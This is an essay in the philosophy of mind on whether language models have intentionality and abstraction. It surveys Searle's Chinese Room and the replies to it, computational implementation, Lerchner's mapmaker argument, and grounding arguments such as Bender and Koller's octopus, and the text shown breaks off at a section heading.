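# Intentionality and Abstraction as Limits on Language Models

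## What the dispute is about

Large language models are computer programs that learn to continue a passage by training on enormous amounts of text. After further training, they can answer questions, write software and work through mathematical proofs. Philosophers disagree about whether any of this is thinking. Some deny it because they think nothing inside a model is really about anything, and others because they think a model cannot form general concepts from particular cases. Their opponents reply that meaning and concepts consist in how a system uses its states, or in what it can do, and that language models may have them.

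Early in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, replied that AI only simulates intelligence. He argues that intelligence depends on the kind of process that produces the output, so better performance would not make AI intelligent. Two people can therefore agree on every test score and still disagree about whether an AI thinks.

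### Intentionality

Intentionality is the property of a thought, word or state of being about something. The term comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Intentionality is not the same as intending to act. An intention to buy bread has intentionality because it is about buying bread, but so does the belief that the bakery is shut.

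Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He observed that whoever judges, loves or hates must judge, love or hate something. He took this to be what separates minds from everything else: "No physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it." He also noticed that the relation is odd, because its object need not exist. Anyone can admire Sherlock Holmes, for example, whereas Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless both of them exist. Later philosophers have narrowed Brentano's claim slightly. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, exempts anxiety and depression that have no particular object, but counts beliefs, desires and intentions as clear cases.

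Suppose a map shows a footbridge over a river, and a walker who has read the map believes the bridge is there. If a flood has carried the bridge off, the map and the belief are both wrong. The blue line on the map represents the river only because a cartographer drew it as a record and readers take it as one; in a world without map-readers, it would be a stain. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. The walker's belief is about the bridge whether or not anybody interprets it, so it has original intentionality, which some writers call intrinsic. Tim Crane draws the same distinction in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998), using the sentences of a book instead of a map.

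A thermostat is harder to classify. In a simple one, a metal strip bends as the air warms and, at a set point, opens a switch that turns the heating off. The strip's shape carries information about temperature whether or not anyone looks at it, which can suggest that the device has some intentionality of its own. But nothing in the strip determines what would count as an error. A thermostat hung above a hot radiator will turn the heating off in a cold room, and this could be described either as misrepresenting the room or as correctly registering the warm air around the device. The wishes of the people who installed it would settle which description is right, but then its intentionality is derived.

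*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey article, describes the same problem in an animal. Flies cause a certain neural state in a frog, and bees sometimes cause it too. If the state simply means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and can never be mistaken. Philosophers who want a naturalistic account usually look for the missing standard of correctness in the state's function, which is what evolution or learning selected it to do.

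In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, allowed that machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". He required the ascription to express the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and he thought it useful where it helps someone predict or repair the machine. Searle replied that the study of mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. The disagreement matters because, as Crane remarks, if someone established that a computer had original intentionality, it would be natural to conclude that the computer had a mind.

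### Three senses of abstraction

Abstraction means going from particular cases to something general that applies to new cases. The word covers at least three different achievements: forming a general concept from instances, applying a rule to unfamiliar cases, and grasping a universal. A universal is what many particular things have in common, such as the triangularity shared by all individual triangles.

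Triangles show how these come apart. Suppose an engineer trains an image classifier on ten thousand drawings, half of them triangles, until it sorts fresh drawings correctly. It has formed a general category from instances. Give it a triangle so thin that two of the sides nearly touch and it may well fail, because nothing in its training looked like that. A very short computer program can have the opposite profile. It takes the coordinates of any three points and computes

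$$(x_2 - x_1)(y_3 - y_1) - (x_3 - x_1)(y_2 - y_1)$$

which is zero exactly when the points lie on one line. If the result is anything else, the program reports a triangle. Within the precision of its arithmetic it handles thin triangles and enormous ones, including triangles nobody has ever drawn. But it formed no concept from instances, since a programmer typed the rule in.

Does either the classifier or the program grasp triangularity? Every drawn triangle has a particular size and slightly crooked sides, while triangularity has neither. It is also unclear which universal a machine would have grasped. "Polygon with three sides" and "polygon with three angles" describe exactly the same figures, but thinking of sides is not the same as thinking of angles. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is creatures with a heart and creatures with a kidney, which are the same creatures.) The classifier's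 sorting and the program's output fit both descriptions equally well. Some philosophers require a concept to have determinate content, that is, to have exactly one meaning. By that requirement, neither machine has abstracted, however well it sorts. Feser, who considers forming abstract concepts essential to intelligence, has something this demanding in mind.

Researchers who test language models mostly ask whether the models have learned rules that they can apply to unfamiliar cases. In terms borrowed from statistics, a system interpolates when it handles cases close to its training examples and extrapolates when it handles cases that its training hardly covered. Millière and Buckner describe a test of extrapolation in which Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text where every verb stood right next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words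 separated them. A related test is whether a system applies a rule regardless of content. *Modus ponens* (if P then Q; P; therefore Q) works the same way for whales and for interest rates, whereas a disposition to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" works only for that phrase. Critics such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell suspect that models owe much of their success to such narrow dispositions.

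### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer of units. Training sets the weights automatically.

The network processes tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words, and the fragments need not make linguistic sense. Millière and Buckner's earlier primer, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), reports that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics".

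Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a position in a space of many dimensions. Training moves the vectors of tokens that occur in similar contexts closer together, and directions in the space come to correspond to relations between words. In Word2Vec, a system from 2013, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a point near "queen". Word2Vec had one fixed vector per word, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant a riverbank or a lender. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, uses attention to adjust every vector to its context. At each layer, the vector for a token takes in a weighted mixture of information from other tokens in the passage, with larger weights for the more relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can draw heavily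 on "class". Each layer runs many such operations in parallel and passes its output to the next layer.

From the final layer the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given "To be or not to", it should put a high probability on "be". During pre-training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and works out a penalty, the loss, which is usually

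$$-\log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over a body of text that often contains trillions of words. The model writes by producing a token, adding it to the passage and running again on the longer passage.

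After pre-training, a model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. It may respond to a question with more questions. Developers change this through post-training. They first train the model further on selected examples of requests with good responses, then adjust it using people's rankings of alternative answers, so that it favours the helpful and honest ones.

The most advanced models are further trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. This extends what they can compute, because each written step becomes input to the next, and some problems need more successive steps than one pass through the layers allows. It is less clear whether the written steps are the reasoning. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right. Developers also connect models to search engines,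 databases and other software, and call the resulting systems agents.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from the training objective that a language model "only predicts the next token". The training objective and the objectives added in post-training explain what shaped the model, but they don't fully describe the processes that training produced. Similarly, the fact that evolution selected for reproduction doesn't imply that a person doing long division is only reproducing.

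### What "a real limit" can mean

Whether a machine built this way could have mental states depends partly on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing and avoidance, and anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. Chen and colleagues take this view when they call intelligence "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates".

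People who say that language models face a real limit may have quite different things in view. One is a lack in kind that leaves performance untouched. Searle holds this about computer programs, since he grants that a program might give answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's and maintains that it would still understand nothing. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a case in 1981 that many non-followers of Searle accept: a machine that holds a perfect conversation by looking up each reply in a gigantic stock of prepared answers. The replies are fine, and most philosophers agree that the machine is not intelligent. (Language models are not literally such machines. They do memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.)

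A limit can also be something a machine lacks that prevents it from ever doing certain things. Descartes described such a limit in the *Discourse on the Method*. He accepted that a machine might utter words but thought it inconceivable that one could reply sensibly to whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest human being can.

The limit may instead be a defect of present systems that training could remove. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni took this approach to a well-known weakness of neural networks, their trouble recombining familiar words and structures in new ways. They trained a transformer on a long series of small, randomly generated tasks that required such recombination, and it matched human accuracy on new ones. Critics replied that it still failed on trivial variations, for example when an instruction called for more repetitions than its training examples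 did. The defect had shrunk, and the dispute moved to whether more training could remove the rest.

A machine that converses freely on any subject counts against Descartes's claim. Millière and Buckner report that models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. This result does not affect Searle's position, because he assumed that a machine could converse this well.

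Failures are equally hard to interpret. GPT-3, a model from 2020, handled "940" as a single token but split "941" into "9" and "41", which explains much of why models of that period were poor at adding long numbers. An observer who saw only the wrong sums might have concluded that the model had no grasp of number, when part of the problem was how the digits were split into tokens. Feser also points to mistakes, saying that programs get "tripped up" where words and the concepts they express do not correspond. He accepts that more data may let programs avoid these mistakes, but holds that the result would be a more convincing simulation.

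## The argument that symbol manipulation cannot produce meaning

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program of Schank's kind could answer no, although the story doesn't include this detail, because the programmers had supplied information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story and that the way it worked explained how people understand stories. Searle called this position strong AI. He had no objection to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

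### The Chinese Room

Searle imagined himself, an English speaker who knows no Chinese, locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape alone and choosing which symbols to hand back. Without his knowledge, they call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", the symbols he returns "answers", and the rules "a program". With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English, and answers those just as well. Someone reading the answers could not tell that he understands the English stories but none of the Chinese ones. Because he would be doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concluded that the computer understands nothing either.

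Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reduced the argument to a few lines, which come to this:

1. Programs consist of purely formal rules, that is, of syntax.
2. Minds have contents of their own, that is, semantics.
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics, and is not enough by itself to produce it.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough by itself to produce a mind.

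The Chinese room supports step 3, which Searle regarded as a simple logical truth. One reason to accept it is that the same symbols and rules can have many interpretations. Suppose two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, this game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, so one program could play both. The program's rules don't determine whether its symbols stand for numbers or for squares on a board.

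Searle denied only that anything could think solely because it runs the right program. He thought that machines can think, since brains are machines, and that Martians with a different chemistry might think too. He also accepted that engineers might one day build a device with the brain's causal powers. A language model is a program running on particular hardware, trained on what people wrote and connected to people who use it. To conclude that such a system has no original intentionality, one also needs the premise that its hardware, training and connection to users don't provide any. Searle argued for that separately, in his answers to critics.

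Searle intended the Chinese room argument to cover any program, and it does apply to the transformer. The man in the room could do a model's arithmetic with pencil and paper. A model with a hundred billion weights would require roughly that many multiplications for each token, so at one multiplication a second, he would need more than three thousand years to produce a single token. This doesn't affect the argument's logic, but it should make one cautious about an intuition that rests on picturing a man matching a few cards.

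### The systems reply

Searle tried the example on artificial intelligence researchers and labelled their replies by where they came from. According to the systems reply, from Berkeley, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stocks of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese, so the system would not understand it either.

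That last step does not follow. A laptop can simulate a second computer, and everything in the second computer is then inside the laptop. Yet the simulated computer can crash while the laptop keeps running. So a system can have properties that its host lacks, and understanding Chinese might be one of them.

Searle considered a version of the systems reply in which the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. He objected that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But his critics dispute that this is all it knows. His objection was stronger when he asked for a reason to think the Chinese subsystem understands anything. His critics could offer only that the program produced the right answers, and he had designed the example to show that this could happen without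 understanding. If right answers were reason enough, he added, his stomach would also count as understanding, since at some level of description it too processes information. The memorised rulebook therefore doesn't refute the systems reply, but the reply's defenders still need an account of understanding that explains how the system understands anything.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes the same complaint about the reply and tries to supply the account. An interrogator can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers, so no finite rulebook can list every answer, and the book must contain a general method. Even a table that covered only 100-word conversations in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need $10^{400}$ entries, and the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. Choi defines the intelligence density of a system $S$ as

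$$I(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}$$

where $N$ is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and $C$ is the length of its full description. As a table grows, this ratio shrinks towards zero. A method for multiplying has a fixed length, so its ratio rises without limit as the numbers get longer, and Choi counts a system like that as knowing its domain. Choi then argues that, wherever one can specify which outputs are correct, meaning is just the arrangement of functions that produces them. Step 3 would be false in those domains.

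Searle could accept all the mathematics, because he never supposed that the rulebook was a table, and a man can do long multiplication in Chinese numerals without knowing that they are numerals. Only the definition of meaning contradicts Searle, and no one persuaded by the Chinese room argument will accept it. Choi also leaves the question of where intentionality comes from to a separate work.

### Robots and simulated brains

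Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and limbs. Searle pointed out that anyone who replies this way has given up strong AI, because they have added causal relations with the world to the program. He then imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those the man hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and keeps matching shapes.

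Searle was right that the thesis has changed. The new thesis is still worth considering, since many philosophers think that symbols get their meaning from causal connections with things (how symbols get such connections is known as the grounding problem). The man's ignorance is weak evidence against it. A nerve cell in a person's visual system also doesn't know where its inputs come from, yet the person can see. Searle can infer the robot's ignorance from the man's only if his answer to the systems reply succeeds.

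The brain simulator reply, from Berkeley and MIT, is harder for Searle to answer. In it, a program reproduces the sequence of nerve firings in a Chinese speaker's brain while she understands a story. If we deny that the machine understands the story, we seem to have to deny that she does too. Searle responded by imagining the man operating a huge system of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse and rules for which valves to turn. The system produces answers in Chinese, but he found it absurd to suppose that the man, the pipes or the two together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation reproduces the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's causal power to produce intentional states.

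But Searle never identified that power. He compared the matter to photosynthesis, where chemists can investigate whether a substance other than chlorophyll would work. Chemists, though, can test for the product. There is no agreed test for intentionality that is independent of behaviour and internal organisation, and by hypothesis the simulation matches the speaker in both. Searle has the intuition that pipes cannot understand, but his opponents can ask the awkward question of why neurons should be any better.

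He conceded that people would find it irresistible to credit intentionality to a robot that combined all these features and behaved just like a human being, until they learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. We credit dogs with intentionality partly because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and partly because they are made of similar stuff to ourselves. Since the robot satisfies the first condition, much depends on what it is made of.

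### Whether computation is in the machine at all

In the Chinese Room argument, Searle assumed that a computer manipulates symbols, but by 1990 he had come to think this was a mistake. He argued that a computer contains only voltages that people treat as 0s and 1s, and that on the standard definition of computation almost anything else could be treated the same way. Ned Block, for example, had described logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese. Searle contrasted computers with carburettors, which nobody proposes making out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. A computer only has to fit a description in 0s and 1s, and in his view such a description can fit anything. On that definition, he argued, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure.

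Hilary Putnam had published a proof of something similar in 1988. He considered finite automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and rules for passing from one to the next, and argued that every ordinary physical system realises all of them. Take an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock at four successive moments. Heat and other outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so it passes through four different physical states, $r_1$ to $r_4$. Now define

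$$A = r_1 \text{ or } r_3, \qquad B = r_2 \text{ or } r_4$$

and the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. As Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, points out, the rock would then have the same functional organisation as a human being. A functionalist would have to credit rocks with minds or give up functionalism.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's states are arbitrary lists drawn up after the event, and that the rock fails to satisfy the right conditionals. A program specifies what the machine would do in circumstances that may never arise. If a WordStar user types "k", a "k" appears, and if she had typed "j", a "j" would have appeared. Putnam's list covers only what the rock actually did. If the rock had started in a state not on the list, the list would give no basis for predicting the next one. To implement a given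 automaton, a system needs parts causally arranged so that all the transitions hold, including those that never take place. Very few things, and no walls, have the arrangement that WordStar requires.

This seems to me to defeat the wall example, though two difficulties remain. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) retreated to the weaker claim that, over a limited time, any open system implements the trace of a program's run, meaning the sequence of states the program actually passes through. If consciousness depends on what is happening now, it is hard to see why transitions that never happen should matter to it. But they plainly matter to understanding. Someone who answers "four" to "What is two plus two?" but would have answered "four" to any other question does not know how to add. Bishop's point is therefore a bigger problem for a theory of experience than for a theory of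 meaning.

Shagrir raises the other difficulty, which is that one system may properly implement several automata at once. Suppose an electronic gate gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high counts as 1, the gate computes "and". If high counts as 0, it computes "or". The gate's causal structure fits both descriptions, though it rules out nearly all others.

Searle expected that a better definition of computation would rule out the wall example. His deeper claim was that something is a symbol only for an agent who treats it as one. Similarly, a chair-shaped object found in nature functions as a chair only relative to people who use it or regard it as one. On this account, a language model's intentionality is derived twice over, because people supply both the meanings of its tokens and the convention by which voltages count as tokens.

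Searle admitted that scientists might discover a pattern of events in someone's brain with exactly the structure of a program. That is enough for many functionalists, who can accept the causal pattern, including Chalmers's conditionals, and stop calling it computation. Searle objected that a shared pattern explains nothing, since a word processor simulates a typewriter and nobody thinks this tells us how typewriters work. But a word processor shares only a typewriter's outward behaviour, whereas functionalists mean the inner organisation. In The New York Review of Books, Searle made the more cautious claim that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the idea that brains are intrinsically computers, without saying that nobody could.

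The later argument also weakens a popular use of the earlier one. If symbols exist only relative to observers, then saying that a machine "only manipulates symbols" describes how people treat the machine and doesn't settle what properties it has in its own right. Searle agreed that brains can also be described as running programs.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, has revived the observer argument and aimed it at present-day AI. He works at Google DeepMind, though according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) he states that his findings do not reflect his employer's views. He starts from the usual definition of implementation. A physical system passes from state $p$ to state $p'$, a computation passes from $A$ to $A'$, and the system implements the computation if there is a mapping $f$ such that

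$$f(p) = A \quad \text{and} \quad f(p') = A'$$

In an adding machine, for example, the voltages that stand for "2 + 3" are followed by the voltages that stand for "5". Lerchner asks where $f$ comes from. He accepts that a transistor may settle at 5 volts by itself, as a physical fact. Treating a range of slightly different voltages as the same symbol is a further step, which he calls alphabetization. It requires someone with a finite set of symbols in mind. He calls this agent the mapmaker because "observer" sounds too passive.

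He thinks the mapmaker has to be conscious because concepts come from experience. To form the concept of red, an agent must experience many instances of red and extract what is constant in them. He therefore thinks that consciousness depends on physics, concepts depend on consciousness, and computation depends on concepts. On this view, functionalists who think computation produces consciousness have the order backwards, and making a model larger would not make it conscious.

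Gualtiero Piccinini tried to define computation without a mapmaker, in terms of how a mechanism handles "digits", the physical states that its own organisation distinguishes. Lerchner answers with his "melody paradox", in which a device steps through a fixed series of voltages. The series represents a tune, the same tune backwards, or a stream of share prices, depending on the key somebody applies. The example works against the view that voltages fix what they represent, but it doesn't refute Piccinini, who aimed to define computation without representation. On his account, a device could run the same computation whether its digits stood for notes or for prices. Lerchner's better point is that somebody could also divide the voltages more finely or more coarsely, which would change the digits themselves. Piccinini can reply that the mechanism itself treats some voltages as the same and others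 as different, regardless of how an observer divides them.

Lerchner then distinguishes simulation from instantiation. Simulating a process means manipulating symbols that track it, while instantiating it means reproducing its physical dynamics. A graphics processor can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without making any glucose. His critics answer that thinking may be unlike photosynthesis, since a machine that simulates adding two numbers does produce their sum. His own example of the artificial heart supports both sides, because it pumps blood but does not release the hormones that a living heart releases. The two sides disagree about whether thinking is more like the pumping or the hormone release.

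Lerchner supports his answer by pointing out that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and would switch the same way if its symbols meant nothing. But a neuron also fires because the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold. If this means that content has no causal role in the chip, it seems to have none in the brain either. Lerchner avoids this result by holding that a living organism's experience and concepts are physically made of its metabolic activity. That may be true, but it is a substantial claim about what consciousness is. He says his argument needs no complete theory of consciousness, only the assumption that experience respects causal closure, the principle that physical events have physical causes. That assumption may make experience physical, but it doesn't show that experience must be made of metabolic activity.

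Alex Bogdan objects that Lerchner makes consciousness a requirement for having concepts, which risks settling the matter by definition. The paper addresses a related objection, that clustering algorithms already form abstractions without experiencing anything. Lerchner replies that such an algorithm finds only a dense region in a space of numbers, and that this region is not a concept of red without an experience of red to anchor it. This reply restates the requirement without showing why a state that tracks red things, guides behaviour towards them and can be mistaken about them would still not be a concept of red.

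Lerchner's conclusion is that computation cannot produce *consciousness*. He even grants that a robot with sensors solves the referential part of the grounding problem, because its internal symbols map onto something outside it. And he allows that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical constitution. So someone could accept his whole argument and still hold that a machine's states are about things. To rule that out, one has to add a premise:

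1. Running a program cannot make a system conscious.
2. Only conscious states, or states suitably related to them, have original intentionality.
3. Therefore, running a program cannot give a system original intentionality.

### Whether meaning requires consciousness

Philosophers who accept the second premise usually defend the view that conscious experience is the source of all original intentionality, which is called phenomenal intentionality. The view is appealing partly because it could explain determinate content, which the frog's neural state and the triangle classifier seemed to lack. A person consciously thinking about a triangle's sides seems to be thinking about sides and not about angles. Experience also seems to present the world as being a certain way without anyone having to interpret the experience.

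The obvious trouble is that people believe things while they are asleep. A sleeping geographer still believes that Lima is in Peru. Defenders reply that her belief counts because it could become conscious, or that it borrows its content from conscious thoughts. An opponent can then ask why the mere possibility of a future experience should give a brain state a meaning now. If the answer is that the state would play the right part in her later thinking and talking, its causal role seems to be doing the work, and a machine's states can have causal roles too. (Daniel Dennett avoids the whole issue, because he denies that even human minds have original intentionality.)

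Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness would not be enough for meaning. He imagines a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. She is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, but they mean something only to Egyptologists. Krzanowski says she has procedural intentionality, because her action is directed towards a goal. She lacks semantic intentionality, which consists of states that can be true or false for the subject herself. He thinks semantic intentionality also requires commitment to how things are and the ability, in principle, to recognise one's own mistakes.

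The example shows less than Krzanowski wants it to. Like the Chinese Room, it shows that a conscious agent can produce signs without understanding them. But the copier has other thoughts with content of their own, for instance that the bird she is drawing faces left. Someone who believes that conscious states have original intentionality will cite those thoughts, not the marks she makes. Krzanowski needs an example of a conscious creature with no contentful states at all, and it is far from clear that anyone can describe one. His claim is also compatible with the weaker view that consciousness is necessary but not sufficient for meaning, on which a language model's being conscious would not be enough to establish that its words have meaning.

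### "It only predicts tokens"

Many people reach Searle's conclusion more directly, arguing that a language model cannot understand because it only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner consider this another case of the redescription fallacy, which is to deny that a system has a capacity just because its operations can also be described in more basic terms. One could argue in the same way that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers hitting strings, or that a brain cannot think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

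They do not claim that every argument of this form fails. Such an argument is valid if someone also shows that systems of that description inherently lack the capacity in question. So "it only predicts tokens" needs a second premise, that nothing that works by predicting tokens could understand. Searle has an argument for such a premise, because he maintains that no formal program is sufficient for understanding, whatever it computes. Anyone who uses his argument also faces the difficulties that systems and simulated brains raise for it.

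Krzanowski observes that training optimises today's models to predict tokens without reference to what the tokens mean. He adds that he is describing the training objective, not denying that models have representational structure. Yet he later asserts that a model "lacks any representation of meaning" and that statistical optimisation guides its output. His observation about training does not support this later claim, and inferring one from the other without further evidence is the redescription fallacy.

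He also points out that disturbing a model's internal numbers can make it produce grammatical nonsense, which he takes to show that fluency comes from statistical regularities. But damage to certain areas of the human brain also produces fluent nonsense, as in Wernicke's aphasia, and nobody infers that healthy speakers mean nothing by their words. He adds that a model trained on grammatical but meaningless text would be just as fluent. That is probably right, and it is a good reason not to treat fluency as proof of understanding, but it doesn't show what a model acquires from text that people wrote about real things.

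Krzanowski allows that commitment to truth might in principle arise from a sufficiently complex functional organisation. He claims only that current models, as far as anyone understands them, have no mechanism that would ground it. Knowing the training objective is not enough to establish this claim, because the claim is about what trained networks contain.

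## The argument that words need a link to the world or a speaker's intention

Searle's argument applies to any program, regardless of what it has learned or from what source. Other critics argue more narrowly that language models learned from text, and that text alone cannot teach anyone what words mean.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the difficulty with the example of learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. An English speaker might manage it, much as scholars have deciphered lost scripts, because she already has a language and knows what people tend to write about. But a learner with no first language would only get from one string of characters to another, and would never connect any of them to a real horse or river. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. His solution was to connect some symbols to things through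 the senses and then use those symbols to define others. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence what a zebra is.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that Harnad's concern differed slightly from Searle's. Searle asked whether any computer could understand, while Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything. Harnad's answer allows them to have meaning if the machine has the right connections to the world. A model trained only on text seems to lack those connections, and Harnad still held this view in 2024, when he argued for it in a dialogue with GPT-4.

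### The octopus

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

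The octopus manages small talk well because it has heard plenty of it. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but it can send the sort of congratulations that B used to send, and A will probably be satisfied. Bender and Koller say that the reply makes sense only because A reads a meaning into it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice. The octopus has never come across anything that would help it answer, so A, if still alive, would discover that it isn't B.

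Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey. These intents usually concern things outside language. Understanding an utterance means working out the intent behind it, but the octopus in their thought experiment has seen only the expressions. They conclude that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". In 2021 Bender and other colleagues nicknamed language models "stochastic parrots".

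The bear example gives this argument only limited support. A and B had never discussed bears, so the octopus could not have helped even if it had understood every word they exchanged. A language model's training text, by contrast, includes a good deal about bears and sticks. The claim about form matters more, and Grindrod has a good reply to it. Statistical analysis often recovers facts that nobody recorded in the data, as when astronomers infer an unseen planet from the wobble of a star. Text doesn't label words with their meanings, but those meanings affect where people put the words, so a learner may be able to infer some of the meanings from the pattern. Grindrod accepts that this leaves the harder question of how any amount of pattern could connect a word to the thing it stands for.

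### What a perfect reader could learn

Bender and Koller also imagined a learner who reads huge amounts of program code without ever seeing a program run. They argued that nothing in the code explains how to interpret it, but noted that the tests programmers write complicate this. After a line that sets x to 3, a test may assert that x equals 3. Because programmers expect their assertions to hold, a learner who reads enough of them gets clues to what the code does. Ordinary prose contains similar clues. If people mostly write what is true, "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" indicates that two descriptions fit one animal.

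In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how far such clues could take a perfect learner. They gave it more help than any real body of text would: it can choose any two expressions and any context, and always get a true answer about whether the expressions have the same value there. From finitely many answers, it must build a representation of each expression. It succeeds if the representations alone are enough to tell whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context where both make sense.

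Whether it can do this depends on the language. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it makes sense. Simple arithmetic is like this, since 2 + 6 is 8 in any sum. For these languages, the learner can always succeed by putting all possible strings in a fixed order. For each expression, it goes down the list until it reaches a string with the same value, and it represents the expression by that string's position. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value, and the search always ends because at worst it reaches the expression itself.

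Python is not transparent, because x can be 2 in one program and 50 in another. English isn't either, since "she" refers to different people in different sentences. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small languages, based on Python, for which no method works. Each has a function that reports whether a number is below a fixed limit, which may be infinite and which the learner doesn't know. Suppose the learner asks about every number up to a million and the answer is always "true". The limit could still be either infinite or a million and one. The learner has to stop asking eventually, and wherever it stops, there is a limit that would make it wrong.

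This result weakens the octopus argument in one respect, because it shows that text containing assertions can carry a lot of information about meaning. But the successful learner acquires fairly little. It can identify "2 + 6" and "5 + 3" as having the same value, and it represents that value by a position in a list of strings. Harnad could fairly call this a dictionary with its synonyms grouped together. The negative result gives Bender and Koller less support than one might expect. The learner fails because no finite number of tests can establish that a limit is infinite, and contact with the physical world would not change that. A person who could run the function as often as she liked, but not look up the limit, would fail for the same reason. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, although they expect it to be harder to learn than code.

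A newer result deals directly with what speakers intend. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, write $M$ for the intended meaning, $U$ for the utterance and $C$ for the context, which includes the physical scene and the earlier conversation. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains once a listener has the words is

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

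The first term on the right is the ambiguity that would remain even if the listener knew the context. It is usually small, because people mostly understand each other. The second term is the information the context would have added. When a builder shouts "Slab!", an example from Wittgenstein, his workmates know he wants them to bring one. Somebody who finds the word on a scrap of paper can't tell whether it was an order, a warning or a label. Cheng and Cotterell prove that this uncertainty sets an upper limit on how often any listener can recover the meaning from the words alone, and more training text does not raise that limit.

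But the same limit applies to a person with the scrap of paper, and she understands English. A model in conversation also has the earlier messages, which count as context under Cheng and Cotterell's definition. Their theorem measures what a listener loses by missing the scene. It would support Bender and Koller's conclusion only if a listener who missed the scene could understand nothing.

### Whether words need an intention behind them

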